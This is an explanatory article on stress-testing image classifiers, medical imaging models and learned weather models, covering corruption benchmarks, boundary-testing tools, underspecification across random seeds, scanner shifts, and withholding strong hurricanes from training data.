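An average over severities can also hide the point at which a classifier breaks down. In the invented example, the new classifier is no better than AlexNet in the densest fog. The mean also gives all 15 types equal weight, although a security camera in a car park has to work in darkness far more often than through frosted glass. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this equal weighting by using a language model to choose suitable types of damage for each of six uses, including artificial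 shadows for satellite images.

### When the damage stopped being unfamiliar

When researchers trained classifiers on clean photographs, ImageNet-C measured how well they handled unfamiliar input. Many newer models are trained on huge collections of pictures from the web, including many that are blurred, snowy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found examples of the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score highly on ImageNet-C because it copes well with unfamiliar damage, or only because it was trained on many pictures with similar damage.

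Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some ways of altering training pictures improved scores on ImageNet-C only because the alterations happened to resemble the damage in the test pictures.

Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. The pictures come from ImageNet, but the classifier only has to choose among 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of people and of the best model Li and colleagues list, in percent, averaged over five levels of intensity.

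| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent strokes | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
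| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, stars and squares | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Covers it with scraps of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The new test separates models that perform similarly on clean pictures. Two older networks with 81.2% and 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet scored 19.9% and 33.2% on it. The best model scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but OpenAI and Google have long since replaced both.

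Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift because people used to beat models easily on distorted pictures. Models have improved, since older networks do badly on the same images. The claim that models now recognize degraded pictures better than people do is less well supported, for several reasons.

The overall lead comes from three of the six distortions. Two of these, shapes and stickers, cover more than 90% of the object at the highest level. Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on the background, so that a strip of sea visible between the stickers is enough to produce the answer "boat". In a test of object recognition, a correct answer reached this way is a false acceptance.

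The human sample was also small, at nineteen students. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six people, while the best model is the best of dozens.

Models and people also often fail on different pictures. On a scale where 1 means that two observers err on exactly the same pictures and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, models and people scored between 0.15 and 0.45. A person checking a model's answers may therefore catch some of its mistakes, even if the model is more accurate on average.

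A test this hard might fail models on pictures that nobody could classify. To check, Li and colleagues trained one model on the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so most of those pictures still contained enough information to be classified. They acknowledge that the hardest mosaics and stickers may be too difficult. ImageNet-C has the same problem at its highest severity level, 5, which *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out because the damage often hides the object.

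Researchers still use the older test. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) reports mean corruption error on ImageNet-C and on two successors, one that adds 10 new types of damage and one that adds 12 imitating effects in three-dimensional scenes. This is reasonable for a model trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, since its training included none of this damage.

### Finding the severity at which a classifier fails

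To turn graded damage into a boundary test, the tester sets a required accuracy and raises the severity until the classifier falls below it. Before Li and colleagues retrained their model, it scored 79.9%, 70.1%, 50.8%, 36.1% and 19.4% on images damaged with vertical lines at severity levels 1 to 5. If the requirement is 60%, the model passes at level 2 and fails at level 3.

Level 2 redraws the picture in 178 columns of strokes and level 3 in 112. The tester can make a new set of pictures with 145 columns, check whether the model scores above or below 60%, and keep halving the gap until the limit is precise enough. After training on the distortions, the same model scored 90.0% even at level 5. The earlier limit therefore reflected what the model had learned rather than a lack of information in the pictures.

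Average accuracy may fall steadily even when the labels for individual pictures change erratically. A classifier may mislabel a picture at level 2 and label it correctly at level 3. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion test, ImageNet-P, to measure this instability. It uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways. The score is the share of steps at which the classifier's label changes. The tester can compute it without knowing the correct labels, but has to check ordinary accuracy separately.

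### Pairs of pictures on either side of a boundary

Another way to test a boundary is to look for two nearly identical pictures that receive different labels, as the ages 17 and 18 do in a correct age check. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that finds such pairs, including pairs of handwritten digits.

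1. It takes a digit that the classifier reads correctly and converts the pixels into smooth curves, whose shape depends on a few control points.
2. It makes two copies and moves a control point slightly in one of them.
3. It turns both copies back into pixels and runs the classifier. Each copy's score is the classifier's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit, so a wrong answer has a negative score.
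4. It multiplies the two scores. If the copies score 0.3 and −0.1, the product is negative, which means that the classifier got one right and the other wrong. The pair lies across the boundary.
5. It stores such pairs, preferring those whose members are close together and unlike the pairs it already has. Then it alters the most promising candidates and repeats the process.

Riccio and Tonella used DeepJanus on two digit classifiers, one with 99.1% accuracy on ordinary test data and one deliberately trained badly, with 84.3%. They showed people 90 misread digits from each. People read 82 of the weak classifier's 90 as the original digit, but only 69 of the strong one's, and they were much less sure of those 69. This is expected, since a good classifier's boundary lies close to where people start to hesitate. Still, those 69 digits are genuine errors by the strong classifier.

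The same study also tested two versions of a network that steers a simulated car from camera images, and checked the generated roads against an American guideline for how sharply a road may bend. The well-trained version left its lane on 142 roads, only one of which met the guideline. The badly trained version left its lane on 229 roads, 56 of which met the guideline.

DeepJanus needs a compact description of the input, such as the curves that form a digit or the control points that define a road. Nobody has written one for photographs of dogs, so newer tools use image generators, which have learned such a description from examples.

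*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents a boundary-testing tool called Mimicry. It generates a picture, say of a car, and looks up the classifier's second most likely label, perhaps "truck". It then generates a picture of a truck and blends the two in the generator's internal description, where some layers control shape and others texture or colour, until the classifier is about equally confident in both labels. Mimicry is a black-box test. It came closer to the boundary than DeepJanus, especially on more complex pictures. However, it blends many features at once, so the tester can't tell which one changed the label. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a tool that changes one feature at a time.

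The latest tools use diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a tool that generates a picture and then adjusts a helper network attached to the generator to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label while limiting changes to the picture. HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than Mimicry and another diffusion-based tool in about the same time, and people rated its pictures as up to 90% more realistic. Unlike Mimicry, it needs access to the classifier's inner workings, because it calculates how each small change would affect the output.

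### When the picture no longer matches its label

An image generator can turn a goldfish into a shark while altering a picture, whereas a fog overlay can only hide the goldfish. A classifier that then answers "shark" is right, but the test counts its answer as a failure. This risk is greatest near the boundary between two classes. According to *NatADiff* (2025), another diffusion-based method, pictures pick up more and more cues from the other class as they approach the boundary.

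Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often generated inputs are invalid, which spoils a test. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels in use. Ordinary programs can reject invalid input, as a square-root function rejects a negative number, but a classifier of animals will label a photograph of a car as some animal. A valid picture can also no longer show what the original showed, so they checked for this separately.

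One study ran five generators, including DeepJanus, on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Every generated picture had made a classifier fail. Two of the study's 220 human judges assessed each picture, and the study left out pictures on which the two disagreed about validity.

Results were worst for house numbers, where on average only 38% of the valid pictures still showed the original digit, a 5. Of the house numbers generated by Sinvad, 90% were valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. A tester who trusted Sinvad's output would have reported many failures, nearly all of them cases where the classifier had correctly read the new digit. For handwritten digits, 93% of the valid pictures generated by DeepJanus kept their label.

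Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic checks, both of which use a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures like those in the training data. If the network rebuilds a new picture badly, the check rejects the picture as unfamiliar. The checks matched people's judgements 78% of the time. On ImageNet they accepted every picture, including the 40% of Sinvad's pictures that people found meaningless, because the network could rebuild almost any texture. They also rejected about two-thirds of one tool's handwritten digits because of their grey background, although people could read most of them. Neither check can detect whether a 5 has become a 6.

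Later studies respond to this objection by having people judge test pictures. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that combines several measures of how much a picture has changed and learns from a person's judgments of selected cases. Its accuracy was at least 12.9% higher on average than that of earlier checks. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) has several people judge each picture's validity and label. The HyNeA study also lets judges answer "unsure" and counts those answers as a sign of a bad test.

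People still have to decide the correct label, which limits how many generated failures a tester can confirm. It also limits what a boundary test can establish, because if an image is halfway between a 5 and a 6, neither answer is wrong. The useful result is a pair of pictures that people label the same but the classifier labels differently.

### From random noise to the smallest harmful change

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier's error rate under random noise largely predicts how small a successful adversarial attack can be. The two tests seem very different, because noise changes every pixel at random and a good classifier usually still labels the image correctly, whereas an attack computes the small change that does the most harm.

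A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in it. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so the space has n = 150,528 dimensions. In a hypothetical case, a classifier labels the picture correctly but mislabels everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d from it. Noise then changes each number by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

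Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a single normally distributed number, also with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. An error occurs when it exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and d is 0.23. The length of the noise is about σ√n = 0.1 × 388, or 39. Random noise of that length causes an error 1% of the time, but a change about 170 times shorter always causes one if it points in the right direction. With black as 0 and white as 1, a change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture alters each number by about 0.0006, which is too little to see.

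The formula also shows why reducing errors under noise does so little to stop an attacker.

| Error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting a classifier's error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance from the original picture to the nearest misclassified one. A stress test with random noise would show a 10,000-fold improvement, but an attacker could still fool the classifier with an invisible change.

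### What holds for curved boundaries

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is not exact for them. Ford and colleagues compared its predictions with the nearest errors they could find by attack, and the two were close for most test pictures. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so a low rate of one error does not rule out a different error much closer to the original picture.

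Part of the result holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate under noise is μ (below one half), then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example, at least half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of a picture the classifier gets wrong.

That guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the clean picture. A classifier could be right everywhere inside a huge sphere around the clean picture and wrong everywhere outside it. If 1% of the noisy copies fell outside, the clean picture would be about 39 away from the nearest error, but a typical noisy copy would be very close to one. Real classifiers are much closer to the flat case, although Ford and colleagues found an exception in a digit classifier that resisted small attacks better after special training but did no better under noise.

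### Training on one kind of damage

If noise and attacks expose the same weakness, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared a normally trained network with one trained on noisy pictures and one trained on pictures altered by attacks, a method called adversarial training. Adversarial training also helped against noise and blur, and noise training gave some protection against attacks, though less than adversarial training.

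Both methods made the networks less accurate in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe change in contrast, the normal network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate. A developer who tested only noise and attacks would have seen improvement in every test and missed this loss of 30 percentage points.

The gains from noise training can also be very narrow. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over the five severities, when Gaussian noise was added directly to the pictures. On the published ImageNet-C files, which add light JPEG compression to the same kind of noise, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network scored 57% without the compression and 10% with it, although a person can hardly see the difference. These results are from 2019, and models trained on web pictures, many of them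 JPEGs, may be less sensitive to compression.

Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick first check on any claimed defence against attacks. Several published defences had appeared to work only because they made it hard for the attack to calculate how to change the picture, and none of them improved accuracy under noise. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence made labels considerably more stable under ordinary small changes, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

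## Medical image models: equal accuracy, unequal results under stress

A developer who trains the same medical image model ten times may get ten models that are equally accurate on ordinary test pictures but differ in accuracy on pictures from a new camera. The ordinary test can't show which of the ten to use, so stress tests can help developers compare models as well as find faults in a single one.

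### Many models with one score

A neural network starts training with random weights and usually receives the training pictures in random order. The random seed determines both. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few mistakes, and in a large network many different sets of weights can achieve this.

Suppose a clinic photographs the retinas of its sickest patients with an older camera that tints the pictures yellow. If two models are trained on the clinic's pictures with different random seeds, one may rely on small bleeds in the retina while the other relies partly on the tint. Both do well on new pictures from that clinic, but the second will miss cases in a clinic with only modern cameras.

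D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on ordinary test data. To put this in symbols, let f be a model that the procedure can return, R(f) its error rate on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, and R₀ the lowest such rate among these models. The tied models are those for which

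R(f) ≤ R₀ + ε

where ε is a difference too small to matter. The procedure is underspecified if this set contains models that behave differently. This matters in practice when the error rate under some relevant stress, S(f), varies widely within the set.

Two hypothetical models get the same score on a standard test of 1,000 images, 900 from camera A and 100 from camera B.

| | Correct, camera A | Correct, camera B | Standard test | Hospital with equal use of A and B |
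|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90% | 90% |
| Model 2 | 837 of 900 (93%) | 63 of 100 (63%) | 90% | 78% |

A tester who breaks the results down by camera will see the difference, but only if the test includes pictures from camera B.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the conditions where the model is used. If every model relies on the yellow tint because the training pictures contain no better clue, the problem is a mismatch and the developer needs different data. Underspecification means that only some models rely on the tint, so the same training procedure can also produce a good model, and the developer needs a way to identify that model.

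### A new camera and different skin types

In a paper first posted in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested this on two medical systems under development at Google. One detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the other recognises common skin conditions. For each system, they trained ten models that differed only in the random seed.

The retinal models performed almost identically on the standard test of 3,712 pictures. Their scores varied more on 287 pictures taken with a type of camera absent from the training data. Scores vary more by chance on a smaller test set, so D'Amour and colleagues checked whether the set's size could explain the extra variation. They got z = 2.47, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 0.7% of the time.

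The skin models' overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but their accuracy on some skin types varied more. The clearest case was type IV, moderately brown skin (p = 0.03). This is weaker evidence, since one such result among several skin types could easily be due to chance. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, add that trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs and may have made mistakes.

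In both experiments, the spread under stress is given relative to the spread on the standard test, not in percentage points. The results show that the standard test did not determine how well a model would perform under stress, but they don't show whether the worst of the ten models was slightly or dangerously worse than the best.

The same team also trained 50 ordinary image classifiers with different random seeds. The models had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more on some of the graded corruptions in ImageNet-C. Good accuracy on one type of corruption was a poor predictor of accuracy on another, so a developer who picks the model that handles blur best may get one that handles low contrast badly.

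### How much depends on the seed

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on ordinary medical test data. They trained 1,500 models on CT scans, X-rays, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and pictures of blood cells, with 50 models for each combination of dataset and network design. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the starting weights of their last layer.

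The main experiments used 1,000 models, and all but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Even so, accuracy within one ultrasound group differed by up to 16%. The models that did best on the validation data, which developers use to choose between models, often did worse on the test data.

The 50 models disagreed on 1.2% of the pictures in the most stable group and on about half in the least stable. Where they disagreed, a patient's diagnosis would depend on which random seed the developer happened to use.

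Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, worked out what this does to claims that one method beats another. Earlier studies had found that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, so they assumed one point. If s is the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of test pictures, the total uncertainty in the difference between two methods is

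√(s² + 1² + 1²)

A larger test set reduces s but not the other two terms. Even with unlimited test pictures, the uncertainty is 1.4 points, and a method would have to lead by about 2.3 points for its developers to be 95% confident that it is better. With realistic test sets, Sanchez and colleagues estimate that the lead must exceed three points. Their figures for seed variation come from datasets of a few hundred pictures, and they expect less variation on larger datasets. The other two terms apply to methods that someone will train again. For two finished models, a large enough test can establish which is more accurate on that kind of picture.

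### The same mole, photographed twice

*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The classifiers matched or outperformed dermatologists on the usual measures. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen mole.

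They then rotated the pictures, flipped them horizontally and changed their brightness and contrast. None of this changes the right diagnosis, so the test can use the simple metamorphic rule that the model's answer should stay the same. Depending on the test set, the changes led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

On pictures that a veterans' hospital in San Francisco had received for remote diagnosis, the model's answer flipped for 16 of 101 lesions. The model was less consistent when clinic staff had taken more than one picture of a lesion during the same visit. Its recommendation differed between pictures for 24 of 79 such lesions.

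Most changes in the predicted probability of melanoma were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points. But a clinic has to turn the probability into a decision, and the threshold that matched the dermatologists' sensitivity on the hospital's pictures was 20.9%. If a lesion's score moves from 20% to 22%, the decision changes from reassuring the patient to considering a biopsy. Such changes barely affect the AUROC, which depends only on how lesions rank against each other.

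A lesion counted toward the 22% if any one of the changes produced a wrong answer, so the figure is not the error rate for a single rotated picture. Young and colleagues also didn't check how often dermatologists change their minds about a rotated photograph. The results from the repeated photographs are harder to dismiss, because the clinic took those photographs in its normal work.

On the hospital's pictures, the model's confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but it was right 77.2% of the time. Young and colleagues also gave it pictures of two kinds of growth absent from its training data, and it labelled some of them melanoma with as much confidence as real melanomas. The patients were mostly older and white, so the study could not test performance on darker skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) tested leading models on a new set of pictures that included diverse skin tones and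 uncommon diseases, and their AUROC fell by 29% to 40% from their original results.

### Tissue slides from different scanners

Many recent stress tests concern pathology, where a laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue and scans it into a digital picture. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large network that converts each picture into a list of numbers, and train a small classifier on those numbers. A weakness in one foundation model can affect many products built on it.

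The numbers a pathology foundation model produces from a slide should describe only the tissue. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, the numbers from nine of the ten could be used to identify the hospital a slide came from with 93% to 99% accuracy. This information also affected classifiers, as many of their mistakes involved confusing slides from the same hospital.

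*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures how far biological features outweigh features of the hospital. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust.

Slides from different hospitals also come from different patients, so it is hard to tell which differences are due to the equipment. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 14 models on images of the same slides from different scanners. The AUROC stayed largely stable, but the models' scores shifted.

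A change of scanner can alter which samples are flagged without altering the AUROC. Suppose a model gives two cancers scores of 0.6 and 0.8 and two healthy samples 0.2 and 0.4, and the laboratory flags anything above 0.5. When the same samples are imaged on a second scanner, every score is 0.15 higher. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUROC is unchanged, but one healthy sample now scores 0.55 and becomes a false positive. A buyer who saw only the AUROC would think the scanner made no difference.

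Researchers disagree about whether bigger models will solve the problem. Kömen and colleagues found that models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness in the scanner study. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found that several performed well on new stains and scanners, particularly after training that included a few slides with varied staining.

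*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that a change of scanner reduced model performance in 11 of 14 settings. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT.

### Which stresses matter in a clinic

A model can fail a stress test under conditions it is unlikely to meet in a clinic. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models on chest X-rays with simulated noise. Severe electronic noise lowered the Dice score of models that trace the outline of the lungs by 0.843, on a scale from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match). Models that label diseases were less affected. The comparison is useful to developers, but a radiographer who saw noise that severe would probably repeat the X-ray.

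The opposite mistake is to test only changes that are easy to make. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked whether results from such tests predict how a model performs on a real new scanner. They trained 18 classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, half on images from Philips machines and half on images from IDC machines, then tested each classifier on images from the other make.

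For comparison, the researchers applied five standard changes, such as blur and higher contrast, to X-rays from the original make of scanner. They also used a generative model to produce "what if" X-rays, which show the same patient's chest as the other make of scanner might have recorded it. This model converts an X-ray into an internal description, replaces the scanner label and rebuilds the image.

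The classifiers performed worse on Philips pictures and better on IDC pictures. Estimates based on the standard changes understated the drop and missed the improvement. Across all 18 classifiers, estimates from the best standard change had a correlation of 0.30 with the real difference in performance, compared with 0.93 for estimates from the generated pictures.

This is good evidence that the generated pictures predict which change of scanner will do harm, but much weaker evidence that they can be used to choose between models. The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, and the reported rank agreement (a Kendall's τ of 0.49) means that the test put 114 pairs in the right order. In 81 of the pairs, one classifier's performance fell and the other's rose, and the test predicted every direction correctly. If it ordered all 81 of those pairs correctly, it ordered only 33 of the other 72 correctly, about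 as many as expected from guessing.

The generator also needs training images from the new scanner, though not their diagnoses, so the method doesn't work for a scanner that nobody has images from. The method was less accurate on mammograms. For one scanner, its predictions were off by an average of 3.1 points, only slightly better than the 3.3 to 4.0 points for the standard changes.

No single list of stresses will suit every product. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) considers deliberate manipulation a plausible risk for a system for kidney cancer slides, but its main concern for one that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays is a difference between the patients in training and those in the clinic. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* treats differences between smartphones as clinically relevant for skin models because they affect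 lighting, resolution and distance. Testers can sensibly start by listing what varies where people will use the product and taking repeated pictures of the same patients there.

### Choosing a model by its stress-test score

If ten models tie on the standard test, the obvious next step is to pick the one with the best stress-test score. Part of that score will be luck. Suppose all ten are really 90% accurate on pictures from a new camera, and the tester has 287 of them, as in the retinal experiment. The standard error of each score is

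√(0.9 × 0.1 / 287) = 1.8 percentage points

The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring model would appear 92.7% accurate. The effect is smaller in practice because models tend to make some of the same mistakes, but the top score will still be too high.

A more serious problem is that developers may tune a model until it passes the stress test. Ford and colleagues tried training with noise, and it barely helped on a slightly different noisy test. Similarly, a model chosen or trained for three particular scanners may do no better on a fourth.

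The remedy is to keep some of the stresses out of development. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, do this for models that recognise dividing cells. They exclude one scanner's images from all training decisions, so the result on that scanner is a fair estimate of performance on a new one. Developers can use the other scanners freely. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, for example, describes training a model to give matching descriptions of the same piece of tissue under different scanners and stains. Good results on scanners used this way are no longer evidence of how the model will perform on unfamiliar ones.

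Lockfisch and colleagues run several of the tied models on each image instead of choosing one. They accept the answer if enough of the models agree, and otherwise send the case to a doctor. This improved accuracy and stability on ordinary test data. However, it can't catch mistakes that all the models share, and they may all fail on a new scanner.

### Stress tests and hospital trials

*Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, a review, calls stress testing necessary but considers randomised trials, with and without the AI model, the optimal test. A trial can show whether doctors follow the model's advice and whether patients benefit, which tests on altered images cannot. Testing on local patients can also reveal problems that earlier validation missed. Kennedy, writing for the trade site HealthITAnalytics, describes a previously validated group of mammography models that performed worse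 in a diverse US population, with a decline for some subgroups.

A well-run trial is clearly better evidence than a stress test of whether a product helps patients in a given hospital, but it is less suited to finding out where the product stops working. A hospital with two scanners can't learn from its own trial how the product would perform with a third, and it may see too few patients from a small group to notice a high error rate among them. Stress tests can cover both cases before any patient is at risk. They can also show that a model isn't ready for a trial, for example because its answer changes when an image is rotated.

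Underspecification also limits how long a trial's result remains valid. The trial tests one set of weights. If the developer retrains the model with the same method and data but a different seed, the new version may match the old one on the standard test and still do worse on one camera or skin type. Repeating a trial after every update is rarely practical, but the developer can repeat a stress test in an afternoon. D'Amour and Heller point out that medical reporting guidelines already ask for external validation, which means testing on data from elsewhere, and that regulators impose further checks on medical devices. They recommend that developers also write a stress-testing protocol for each product and revise it as the product's uses change.

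## Weather models: storms stronger than any in the training data

Forecasts matter most before the worst storms, but a learned weather model's training data may contain no storm that strong. Researchers can't collect measurements of storms that haven't happened, so they leave real storms out of the training data and test the model on them, check its forecasts of record-breaking weather, or give it artificial weather whose behaviour they can work out from physics.

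### How a learned model makes a forecast

A learned weather model covers the globe with a grid, typically of about a million points a quarter of a degree apart. At each point it stores numbers such as the temperature, wind and pressure at several heights. If x(t) stands for all these numbers at time t, a neural network N produces the numbers for the next step:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The model uses its own output as the next input, so 20 six-hour steps make a five-day forecast. Developers train the network on about 40 years of past weather. Most use ERA5, a reconstruction that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by correcting a physical model with observations.

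A physical model also moves a grid forward in steps, but it calculates each step from equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture. The steps are much shorter (450 seconds in ECMWF's main model), and a forecast takes far more computing. The same equations apply to ordinary weather and record storms. A learned model relies only on what it learned from past weather, which may not carry over to stronger storms.

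Learned models now beat physical ones on many average scores, but a model can have a good average score and still forecast extremes poorly. The usual score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error over all points. Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If a model's error is 2 units inside cyclones and 1 unit elsewhere, its score is 1.01. Doubling the error inside cyclones to 4 units raises the score only to 1.04.

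### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes fairly little compute to train, and made five versions of its training data.

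Meteorologists rank hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. Stronger storms also have lower pressure at the centre, so Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every snapshot of the globe in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested each version on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is about Category 5 in ERA5.

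| Version | Snapshots removed from training | Forecasts of the 20 strongest storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Strengthen, though not quite enough |
| Rand | 25% at random, sparing those with strong storms | About the same as Full |
| noTC | The 25% with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Far too weak, barely below 980 hPa |
| noWP | Those with such storms in the western Pacific | Strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
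| noNA | Those with such storms in the North Atlantic | Strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

They trained each version five times with different random seeds. For every storm, each trained model made 51 forecasts from slightly different estimates of the weather. Across 20 storms, this gave 5,100 forecasts per version.

The versions differed on Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Full and Rand forecast this about a day late, and the pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of their runs. In every noTC run, the storm weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When Sun and colleagues started noTC from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it again forecast weakening. A few of its runs for the 20 storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable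 and was about to break down.

The usual scores did not show any of this. The Full, Rand and noTC versions were about equally accurate for global weather, for storms of Category 1 and 2, and for the tracks of the strongest storms. A forecaster using noTC would have seen one of the strongest storms predicted in the right place but as a moderate hurricane, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Withholding data makes this a controlled stress test. When an ordinary forecast fails, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked a similar example, started from poor measurements or faced a storm that nobody could have predicted. Here the Full version forecast the same storms from the same starting points, so the storms were predictable and noTC's failure is not a false rejection. Rand had as few snapshots as noTC, so a general shortage of data can't be the cause. Because the storms were real, ERA5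 can serve as the test oracle.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than noTC did. In the western Pacific, noWP matched the Full version on three of the 13 storms. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the input data implicitly include a storm's location, so the network could have learned to expect strong storms only in certain places.

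Training on low-pressure storms of any kind was not enough, however. The noTC data still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while a hurricane's comes from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and their winds are arranged differently. The network could apparently learn from the same kind of storm in another ocean, but not from a different kind of storm with the same pressure.

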